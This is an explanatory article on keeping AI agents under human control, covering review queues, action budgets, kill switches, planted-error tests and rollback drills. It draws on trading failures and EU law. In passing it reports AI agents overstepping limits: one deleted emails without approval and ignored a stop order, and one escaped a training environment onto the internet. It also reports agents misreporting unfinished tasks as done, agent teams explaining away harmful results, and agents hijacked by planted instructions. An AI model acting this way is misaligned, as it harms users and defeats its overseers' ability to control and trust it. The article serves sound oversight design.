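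Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, and an AI reviewer approves 150 and sends the other 50 to a person. The AI reviewer wrongly approves 10% of the harmful actions. The person can review 60 actions an hour and detects 80% of the harmful ones they see, and 96% of the reviews finish within the 20-minute window. Together they stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.96, or 69%, of the harmful actions. If the person instead reviewed 50 of the 200 at random, they would stop 19%.

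The owner can only guess at the 10%, because nobody looks at the actions the AI reviewer clears. A person should therefore check some of them, say five an hour. If these samples join the queue like any other item, the average stay doubles from 6 to 12 minutes. If they always wait behind the other items, those items stay about six and a half minutes on average and the samples about an hour, which is fine for a measurement.

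This calculation assumes that the AI reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of problems will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but only 80% if they miss the same problems. Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same problems, so a second copy may add little.

AI reviewers can also fail because they don't treat the problem as theirs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test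 patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

Single agents mostly favoured safety, while teams sacrificed much more of it. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five and one with two less capable models. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so more capable models don't always have larger gaps.

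The researchers then tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. Each programmer had to revise the work until the reviewer approved it. The researchers also repeated all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap.

The agents' transcripts suggest why. Team members tested the finished program less often than a single agent would, and they more often ignored the harmful results they saw, explained them away or left them to someone else. Each agent kept to its own part, as its developer usually wants. A reviewer who checks only one part has the same limited view.

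It worked reliably when the manager wrote a document stating what the whole system must achieve and also made one agent responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file. Appointing this safety lead without the document worked less consistently, and the document alone helped only modestly.

These teams were building software, not checking a queue of live actions, and the study counts the single agent's choice as the right one. The same design is still easy to apply to a queue. The shop could give one AI reviewer the whole outcome to check, including the published list, the emails and the orders that followed. The reviewer would need a written standard and the power to hold any effect. A named employee should receive whatever it holds, because otherwise it can pass on a problem that nobody has to deal with.

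## Limiting how much unreviewed action can build up

An action budget caps the estimated effort needed to undo an agent's unreviewed actions. Once the agent reaches the cap, it has to do less until people catch up on reviews. Without a budget, the agent doesn't slow down when the review queue is overloaded.

The idea combines older practices, mainly the limits brokers place on trading programs and the error budgets software teams use to decide when to stop releasing changes. A few recent papers propose something similar for agents. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) sets a price on each action and allows it only if the price fits within a reserve, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes limiting money, risk and human attention together. The idea has had little direct testing on agents, and the closest test so far is a simulation.

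### What each action costs

The software that carries out the agent's calls keeps a running total of what it would take to undo the actions still awaiting review. Before an action commits, it estimates the resources needed to undo that action, plus any harm that would remain afterwards. If adding this estimate would take the total over a set limit, the action doesn't go ahead. The software subtracts the estimate once a reviewer approves the action or someone has corrected the mistake.

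The charge rises as the undo window closes. For example, the tool shop can cancel the builder's order for 40 drills for free until 17:00 and for €240 after that, so the charge is zero at first and then €240. If the supplier takes nothing back after delivery on Friday, the charge then rises to €2,400, which the shop could lose if it has no use for the drills.

These jumps can overdraw the budget. Ten such orders would add nothing to the account at 16:00 and €2,400 at 17:00, when it is too late to refuse any of them. The software should therefore start by charging each action the highest amount it is likely to reach before somebody reviews it. If reviews take two hours, the software charges nothing for an order placed at 10:00 and €240 for one placed at 16:00. An email cannot be undone, so the software charges its full possible loss as soon as the agent sends it.

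The agent shouldn't set its own charges, because a hijacked agent could describe a nonrefundable payment as refundable. In *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use a separate register of tools to set the charges, and any action the register can't identify gets the highest charge that could apply. They also suggest separate budgets for losses that have no common unit, such as money and leaked personal data.

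### How fast the agent can work

By Little's law, the number of unreviewed actions is the agent's rate multiplied by the review delay. Multiplying that by the average charge gives the total on the account, so the highest rate the agent can sustain is

actions per hour = budget / (average charge × review delay)

With a budget of $20,000, an average charge of $50 and a delay of two hours, the agent can take 200 actions an hour. At that rate, 400 actions are waiting for review, and together they use the whole budget. Agents work in bursts, so the owner should plan for a lower average rate.

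If reviewers can't keep up, the budget slows the agent to their pace. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions an hour and the reviewers clear 60. The backlog grows by 140 actions an hour and fills the budget in just under three hours. After that, the agent can take only 60 actions an hour.

An owner who wants more output can get it by reviewing faster, since halving the review delay doubles the rate at which agents can act. Competition therefore encourages owners to improve review, whereas with an ordinary queue it encourages them to neglect it. But approving actions without reading them frees up the budget just as quickly. A budget therefore needs some check on reviewers, such as planting errors to see whether they catch them, or it will encourage careless review.

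Holding back the few actions that are expensive to undo can also let the agent do more within the same budget. If 190 of the 200 actions cost $10 each to undo and the other ten cost $810 each, the average is $50. If the owner holds those ten for approval, the average for the rest falls to $10, and the same budget allows 1,000 actions an hour.

### Small actions that add up

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. If the shop blocks orders above €500, an agent can still buy 2,000 drills by placing 250 orders of €480, each for eight drills. Cancelling all of them would cost €12,000, the same as cancelling a single order for 2,000.

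People split orders like this without meaning any harm. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's banking supervisor, describes how an exchange rejected an order from a London firm owned by Citigroup in May 2018. The order was to buy 3,516,027 shares, which exceeded a limit of €20 million per order. Staff split it in two and resubmitted both parts. The first part reached the closing auction with no price limit and without the sell order that should have matched it. It pushed the price up, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

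An agent can also run up a large total by repeating a small action. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent tried to fix a corrupted entry with more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. Each call cost only about $3.30, so no sensible limit per call would have stopped it. A total limit of $500 would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or roughly half a minute.

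The limit on unreviewed actions has to cover all of an owner's agents together, because agents that receive the same information may all act on it at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company wanted to keep its possible losses below $250,000 a day. Partway through the day, a jump in a supplier's prices gave every agent a reason to buy immediately.

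With only individual limits, the company exceeded its $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents and the same company limit, its exposure averaged 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept the company within its limit in every run, regardless of the number of agents. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces got all of it past the individual limits, but only $459,000 past the shared budget.

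Under the shared budget, all the routine purchases before the price jump went through, but only 14% of those during the rush did. Routine purchases afterwards had to wait for the next period because the rush had used up the budget. When a person could approve up to 50 extra purchases per period, 93% of the later purchases went through, which added $75,000 of exposure that someone had knowingly accepted.

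The researchers also tried stopping all the agents once losses reached $250,000. This worked almost as well if the company saw its losses instantly. If it saw them 50 steps late in a day of 1,000 steps, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

This method depends on accurate charges. When the charges were half what they should have been, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs without noticing. When they were four times too high, the agents could spend only 5% of what they wanted to, but an owner would quickly notice that. A trickier problem is that one event can cause a rush of actions and make them harder to undo. The charges were based on the company recovering about 75% of the value of a bad purchase. When the price jump reduced this to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while its account still looked safe.

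The simulated agents bought at random and involved no language models. But Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found in recorded runs of real agents that a planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, so their assumption that agents go wrong together seems realistic. The simulation left out refunds, and its budget refilled over time whether or not anyone had reviewed the agents' actions. Nobody has tested how well a budget works when it refills only as reviewers check the actions charged to it.

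### What happens as the budget runs out

It is better to restrict the agent in steps than to stop it completely when it reaches the cap. A complete stop would hold up work that carries no risk and would tempt the owner to raise the cap. The percentages here are only examples.

| Trigger | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| Less than 60% of the budget used | Everything it is normally allowed to do |
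| 60% used | Only actions the shop can reverse by itself, such as editing unpublished drafts |
| 80% used | Prepare staged effects, but release nothing |
| More staged work than people can review before it goes out of date | Shadow runs on a copy |
| Signs that the agent itself is faulty | Nothing |

Staged effects add nothing to the account because nobody outside has seen them, so the last two steps need their own triggers. A shadow run no longer produces anything the shop can use, but it shows whether the agent is still making the mistake.

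The agent should always be able to take actions that reduce the exposure. If a full account blocked its tools for cancelling orders, the shop would be stuck with the drills. The software should also lift a restriction only once the account has fallen well below the threshold that triggered it, or the agent will switch between restricted and unrestricted with every review.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes similar steps for military drones. Each tool call uses up part of a drone's "irreversibility budget", and a drone that has used up its budget pauses until a person authorizes it to continue. In a hypothetical mission, eight drones have 5 points each but share a limit of 25, so they can't all use their full budgets. The system also treats the remaining budget as one of six measures of human control, and restricts the drones according to whichever measure is worst. The drones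 go from normal operation to reversible actions only, then to needing approval for every action, and finally to a preset safe behaviour. Nobody has tried this on real drones.

Claude Code takes a simpler step of this kind when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six alternatives to allowing or denying an action: pausing, asking a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the action, postponing it and rolling it back.

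Each restriction should also alert a named person. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe what can happen without an alert. In 2021, a Google program that reduces unused computing quotas received wrong data and scheduled a cut that would leave a critical service with far less quota than it needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

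### Error budgets at Google

Google's reliability teams accept that no service works all the time, and treat the failures they allow as a budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an online game with a reliability target of 99.9%. Its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, so if the game receives a million requests in four weeks, the budget allows 1,000 of them to fail.

If more than 1,000 requests have failed over the last four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the game is back within its target. Halting changes makes sense because they cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. Players can still use the game in the meantime. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to investigate it and fix the underlying cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes about how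 the budget is calculated.

In a policy Google Cloud describes, automated alerts first warn the reliability engineers that a target is at risk, and the engineers ask the developers for help if they can't protect it alone. The engineers block releases once the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

An agent's owner could copy this by letting the current version keep working but freezing new instructions, tools and permissions. An error budget can't replace an action budget, though, because it counts failures that users have already suffered and recovers as old failures drop out of the four-week window. An action budget counts actions that may turn out to be harmless, and it recovers only when people review them.

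There is little evidence on how well error budgets work. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), a survey of 572 people in the industry conducted for Google and the publisher O'Reilly, found that 46% used reliability targets. Of those, 90% took some action after missing a target, but only 12% reconsidered their targets after overspending an error budget. The answers describe what teams do, so they don't show whether freezing releases made services more reliable.

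According to the USENIX article, error budgets worked well for relatively simple web services but are no longer enough for products where some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, must never happen. Action budgets have the same limitation. An agent with $20,000 left in its budget shouldn't be able to publish the customer list just because somebody estimated the damage at $15,000. The owner should forbid such actions or hold them for approval, however much of the budget is left.

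### Limits that US brokers must have

United States law requires stockbrokers with direct access to a market to cap the total financial exposure their orders can create. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, a broker's systems must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on credit or capital (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). They must also reject orders that are too large or look like duplicates. The size limits can apply to each order or to orders over a short period. Limits over a period make it harder to avoid the cap by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

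The broker must directly and exclusively control these financial limits, so a customer can't adjust its own. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Limits can be ineffective. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists problems FINRA has found at firms. Some set unreasonable limits or had no procedure to ensure that temporary increases ended. Others relied on several systems without considering the total across them. An agent's owner could easily make the same mistakes, for example by doubling a budget for a busy week and forgetting to lower it again.

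### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers, set out to install new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on.

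The first signs came at 8:01 on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old program. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server kept trading after it had filled customers' orders, because a 2005 change had disconnected the code that counted the shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

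Senior staff almost immediately saw a huge position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too.

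By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million within a second. A working limit would have prevented almost all of the loss before anyone understood the fault.

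The SEC also found that Knight's engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup's basket, 2 May 2022

A later mistake at the same Citigroup firm in London lets us directly compare limits that people can override with limits they can't. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the one field the trader checked showed 58 million with a minus sign.

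| Control | Stopped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Pop-up warnings that the trader could override | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

The first pop-up contained 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 that came from hard limits, and the trader overrode all the others with one click. A second pop-up showed the correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

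The hard limits stopped more than half of the basket. But because they applied to each stock separately, they still let through over 3,000 times the intended amount. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013. According to the FCA, the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit there eleven days after the mistake.

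Monitoring didn't help in time. One team didn't pass on 284 alerts. Another had a system that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and it sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, and had cancelled it by 09:10 after several attempts.

By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger if the trading program had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. An agent's owner can get the same protection by limiting how quickly the agent can release a large batch of changes.

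These are only two cases, and regulators investigate failures, not days when a limit works. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often hard limits prevent losses or how many good orders they block. But both firms could have stopped most of the harm with a limit on the total, and both already had such a limit elsewhere or on paper.

### The kill switch

The last safeguard is a kill switch, for when the limits are wrong or the agent has found a way around them. Anyone who watches the agent should be able to use it without asking a manager, because harm can grow while they wait for an answer. Only someone who knows what went wrong should be able to restart the agent.

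The switch has to work even if the agent ignores it. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete from her inbox and wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. Her instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's memory. The agent had followed the same instruction for weeks on a smaller test inbox.

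A stop order sent as a message works only if the agent reads and obeys it, so a kill switch should block the agent's calls and revoke its credentials from outside. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a check for repeated loops. The paper recommends a switch that covers all of an owner's agents and fails closed, so that the agents stop if the switch breaks.

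An off switch works only if someone uses it. In September 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an agent had reached the internet from a closed training environment and run for two and a half hours. An action budget limits how much an agent can do in that time, provided its calls still go through the software that tracks the budget.

After a stop, nothing the agent prepared should take effect. The switch must therefore stop any other agents the agent has started and cancel its staged effects, scheduled jobs and open approval requests. The switch must also preserve the logs and the list of unreviewed actions, since people will need them to repair any damage.

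Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. If the shop's agent has charged a builder €3,600 but not yet ordered the drills, the builder has paid for drills that won't arrive. If it has updated only half of a price list, a bundle may cost less than one of its parts. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after its orders stopped. An owner can provide one stop that lets the current job reach a safe point within, say, a minute, and another that cuts the agent off immediately. After an immediate stop, a separate program or an employee has to finish or reverse each open job.

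A needless stop also costs money, so the owner needs to decide how much certainty to ask for. Let q be the chance that an alarm is genuine, G the further harm that a stop would prevent, and F the cost of a needless stop. F includes unfinished jobs and sales lost to rivals, unless the rivals have to stop too, as they do in a market-wide trading halt. Stopping is worthwhile if

q × G > (1 − q) × F

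If a needless stop costs $500 and a faulty agent would do another $20,000 of harm, the shop should stop the agent even if 39 out of 40 alarms are false. If the agent has only $4,000 left in its action budget, it can do at most about $4,000 of further harm, provided its actions are charged correctly. Stopping it then makes sense only if at least one alarm in nine is genuine, so employees can take more time to check an alarm before stopping the agent.

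An employee who expects to be blamed for a $500 false alarm will wait too long to use the switch, so the owner should budget for false alarms. One a week costs $26,000 a year, which is worth paying if the switch prevents two $20,000 incidents in that time.

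## Testing whether people can still change the outcome

An owner can have a review queue, an action budget, a kill switch and a log in which an employee approved every change, and still have nobody who would stop a bad change. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a recruitment case in which software marked some candidates "red" and a manager rejected them with a click, relying on the low score. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions. Hiring managers weighed the applications of successful candidates, so an average over all decisions would hide the problem.

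According to the law firm DLA Piper, the self-assessment checklist from EDPS (2026) also covers logs, performance indicators and the analysis of causes after a failure. These are useful, but an owner could have most of them without knowing whether a reviewer would notice a drill wrongly priced at €9. To find out whether people can still change the outcome, somebody has to show the reviewer a wrong price, and somebody has to reverse a real change and check that it is gone.

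### Six measures

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Show reviewers known errors and count those they reject for the right reason |
| Detection delay | Time from the effect until someone able to act notices it |
| Time from detection to reversal | Start at the reviewer's rejection and stop when a customer would see the corrected state |
| Share of reversals that are complete | List every effect beforehand, and count a reversal only if it deals with all of them and destroys nobody else's work |
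| Oldest unreviewed action against its undo window | Divide each unreviewed action's age by its own undo window and report the highest result |
| Overrule rate | Divide the actions that reviewers reject or correct by all the actions they review |

An average detection delay can be misleading because it leaves out the errors nobody found. If reviewers catch three of 20 planted errors within five minutes and never find the rest, the average is at most five minutes. The share of errors caught while they could still be reversed is a better measure. The count should also include errors discovered much later, like the false police tip that Anthropic found after more than two months.

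Age alone is also a poor measure of whether people can still undo an action. An order placed at 10:00 that the shop can cancel until 17:00 has used 43% of its undo window by 13:00. A price cut with a 20-minute undo window that went live 25 minutes ago has used 125%. The shop's software should raise an alarm well before 100%, because reversing an action takes time.

Auditors should take these times from the services that carried out the actions, not from the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

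### Running a planted-error test

The errors should resemble ones the agent has made or could plausibly make, in roughly the proportions that worry the owner. The shop might use misplaced decimal points, prices without tax and an email to the wrong customer list.

As in Anthropic's experiment, a planted error must do no harm if the reviewer approves it. The shop can give each planted item a label that reviewers can't see, and set its software not to carry out any item with that label. Before the test, somebody should approve a labelled item to check that nothing happens.

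AESIA (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error" mode, but only in test environments, because deliberate errors in a live system could lead to real ones. A reviewer who sees a false price might phone the supplier, for example, or correct the real list by hand. But reviewers in a test environment know they are being tested, and may read more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon. For price changes, putting a harmless false item in the real queue is worth the small risk, but for AESIA's own example, a wrong insulin dose, it is much safer to use a separate copy of the system with realistic cases.

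In that example, the doctor has to recognize that the dose is wrong, mark it as an error and give the right one. Scoring the correction as well as the rejection keeps a lucky guess from counting as a catch. The shop also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct items, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

If an automated check filters the queue, the shop should plant some errors before the check to test the whole system, and some after it to test the reviewer. *Human review*, the ICO's guidance for auditors, suggests a similar method called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

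The owner should tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when, and should reveal each planted error soon after the verdict. Reviewers must treat every item as real, or they may dismiss a genuine error as another test. The shop must also keep planted items out of the agent's notes and any training data.

### How many errors to plant

A small test gives a very rough estimate. The intervals in this table assume that each error has the same chance of being caught, independently of the others.

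| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

If c is the expected catch rate and m the acceptable margin on either side, the number of errors needed is roughly

n = 4 × c × (1 − c) / m²

Estimating the catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes 64 errors if the rate is about 80%, and 100 if it is about 50%, the rate that requires the most. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

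A smaller test is enough if the owner only needs to know whether oversight is failing. If the reviewer catches three of 20 errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, which is far too low for a shop that relies on its reviewer to catch most errors. Showing that oversight works is harder, because the reviewer must catch at least 15 of the 20 for the whole range of plausible rates to lie above 50%.

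A reviewer who clears 96 items a day could see five planted errors a day, or 100 in four working weeks. At two minutes each, reviewing the planted errors takes ten minutes a day. Planting many more might keep reviewers unusually alert and inflate the result.

The total can also hide a kind of error that the reviewer consistently misses. A reviewer who catches all 40 misplaced decimal points and none of the ten prices without tax scores 80%, but will let every tax error through. The shop should therefore count each kind of error separately, even if that leaves wide intervals.

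### Running a rollback drill

In a rollback drill, a team makes a small, real change and has the reviewer on duty reverse it. The team should rehearse on a copy, then repeat the drill on the live system, where caches, permissions and other people's work can interfere with the reversal.

For the live drill, the shop could choose a €5 box of screws and have the agent's usual tool reprice it at €4. If a real customer buys one during the drill, the shop loses a euro. One employee orders a box as a customer would, another edits the product's description, and the agent emails the offer to addresses the shop owns. The reviewer then has to restore the price, deal with the order and send a correction, using only the permissions they have on an ordinary shift.

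An observer checks the order, the emails, any bundle that contains the screws, and the website as it appears from outside the shop's network. The colleague's new description should still be there. The drill also needs a separately stored copy of the data and a named person who ends it after, say, 15 minutes and repairs everything by hand. Some drills should take place at night or during holidays if the agent works then.

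Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, so the kill switch needs a drill too. The shop can start a job on a copy of the system that includes a second agent, a scheduled email and an open approval request. An employee then presses the switch, and the observer counts everything that still happens. The count should be zero, apart from steps that bring the current job to a safe stop.

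Drills are better at finding faults than at estimating how common they are. After ten flawless drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. But a single failed drill can reveal an expired password or a backup that nobody can open, and the shop can fix either the same day.

### Why a low overrule rate proves nothing

Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and f the share of harmless actions they wrongly reject. Then

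overrule rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Suppose reviewers wrongly reject one in every 1,000 harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and they catch 90% of the harmful ones, they overrule 0.19% of all actions. They also overrule 0.19% if one action in 100 is harmful and they catch only 9% of the harmful ones. But in 10,000 actions, they miss one harmful action in the first case and 91 in the second.

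A high overrule rate doesn't prove that human oversight works either. CNIL (2024), a file from the French data protection regulator, notes that some people accept a system's suggestions blindly while others reject them on principle, and that human intervention can make results worse. A reviewer who rejects one action in ten at random would have a high overrule rate but catch only about 10% of the harm.

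The rate is still useful for deciding when to look further. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because a reviewer should agree with a very good agent nearly every time. If the rate falls by half after the shop doubles the agent's workload, the shop can plant a few errors to find out whether the agent has improved or the reviewer has stopped reading.

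### A scorecard for the tool shop

Suppose the shop's agent now changes a price every five minutes from 9:00, for a total of 96 changes a day. An employee spends two minutes reviewing each change, in two sittings that start at 13:00 and 17:00. The log has a name, a time and a reason for each verdict, and the queue is empty every evening.

Customers start ordering about 20 minutes after a price goes live, and the shop confirms orders an hour after that, so the undo window is 80 minutes. A reversal takes five minutes, so the employee must notice an error within 75 minutes. Over four weeks, the shop plants 40 errors and runs ten drills. It then changes the schedule and repeats the tests.

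| Measure | Target | Two sittings a day | A sitting every half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Whole 95% interval above 50% | 32 of 40 (64% to 91%) | 31 of 40 (62% to 89%) |
| Median detection delay | Under 75 minutes | **About 170 minutes** | About 25 minutes |
| Detection to reversal | Under 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Complete reversals | All drills | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
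| Oldest unreviewed action | Under 90% of its undo window | **About 300%** | 40% |
| Overrule rate | None | 1.0% | 1.1% |

With two sittings, the employee is good at spotting errors but catches all 32 too late for the shop to prevent any harm by cancelling orders. A change made at 9:00 waits four hours, and even the last change before the sitting waits 101 minutes for a verdict because the employee reviews older changes first.

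Hiring a second reviewer for the same sittings would help little. The two would finish in half the time, but only six of the 48 changes in each sitting would get a verdict within 75 minutes. Training the employee to catch more errors would not help.

Reviewing six changes every half hour takes the same 192 minutes a day, and every verdict arrives within 32 minutes, but the employee has to interrupt other work 16 times a day. If that is impractical, the shop could keep the two sittings and confirm orders after four hours instead of one. This would extend the undo window to 260 minutes, but customers would wait longer for confirmation.

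### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems only. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the tool shop's price agent almost certainly isn't.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must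 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

A rollback drill tests whether people can reverse an output, a kill switch drill tests whether the stop button works, and planted errors test for over-reliance. Article 14 doesn't require any of these tests, and it sets no minimum catch rate or maximum delay. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognize their own bias.

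Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed it. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It did not change the wording of Article 14, but it lets the Commission limit the requirement for some products whose own safety rules protect people equally well.

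Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Owners of agents often replace models, tools and instructions, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on which of these changes count as significant.

### What trading firms already have to test

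The EU has much more specific rules for firms that trade by algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every market it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that knowledge, it could only stop everything, which makes people hesitate to intervene.

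A firm that cancels its orders still holds whatever it has already bought, as Knight Capital found. The regulation therefore requires firms to have a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and a way to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year, including for the loss of staff or data.

Trading firms must test new algorithms separately from live trading. Each year they also run stress tests at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months, without affecting live trading. An AI agent's owner could run a similar test by sending twice the busiest day's actions, with some errors added, through a copy of the review queue. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on a normal day may catch far fewer at double the load.

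Like Rule 15c3-5 in the United States, the regulation requires firms to review their own controls every year. The risk management function writes a report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a department, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. Firms may judge themselves leniently, but these steps at least involve people other than the traders.

During trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch the algorithms, and alerts must appear within five seconds. The firm must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. However, the regulation requires people to respond only "in a timely manner", and doesn't require firms to measure how many bad orders they notice. Fast alerts help little if nobody acts on them, as happened at Citigroup's London firm in 2022.

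### When later review is enough

Except for remote biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't specify whether a person must approve an agent's action beforehand. Nannini and colleagues argue that this depends on the residual risk, the risk left after all other safeguards. In their view, later review is enough if the residual risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is acceptable without prior approval. But people must be able to intervene in real time if an action's irreversibility makes that risk unacceptable. Their examples include emails to third parties, payments and changes to live databases.

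A recruitment agent could rank applicants without waiting, provided a person reviews the ranking before anyone relies on it. Rejection emails would probably have to wait for a decision. To keep a held action from stopping all work, Nannini and colleagues want the system to suspend only the steps that depend on it, and to check those steps again before they run.

This reading fits the words "appropriate and proportionate", and it spares owners thousands of pointless prompts. But it lets the provider decide, in its own risk assessment, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider whose competitors don't wait has a reason to decide that it is. The assessment also depends on how well later review works, which a provider can't know if it has never measured how long it takes to detect problems.

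AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding, takes a stricter view. It does not particularly recommend later review for high-risk uses, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. It usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. In its examples, a doctor approves insulin doses and an official decides on aid for families, and each can study one case at a time. But in Anthropic's experiment, people answering a stream of prompts caught few dangerous commands. Requiring approval for every action of a fast agent could satisfy AESIA's recommendation but protect people less than a hold on a few actions would.

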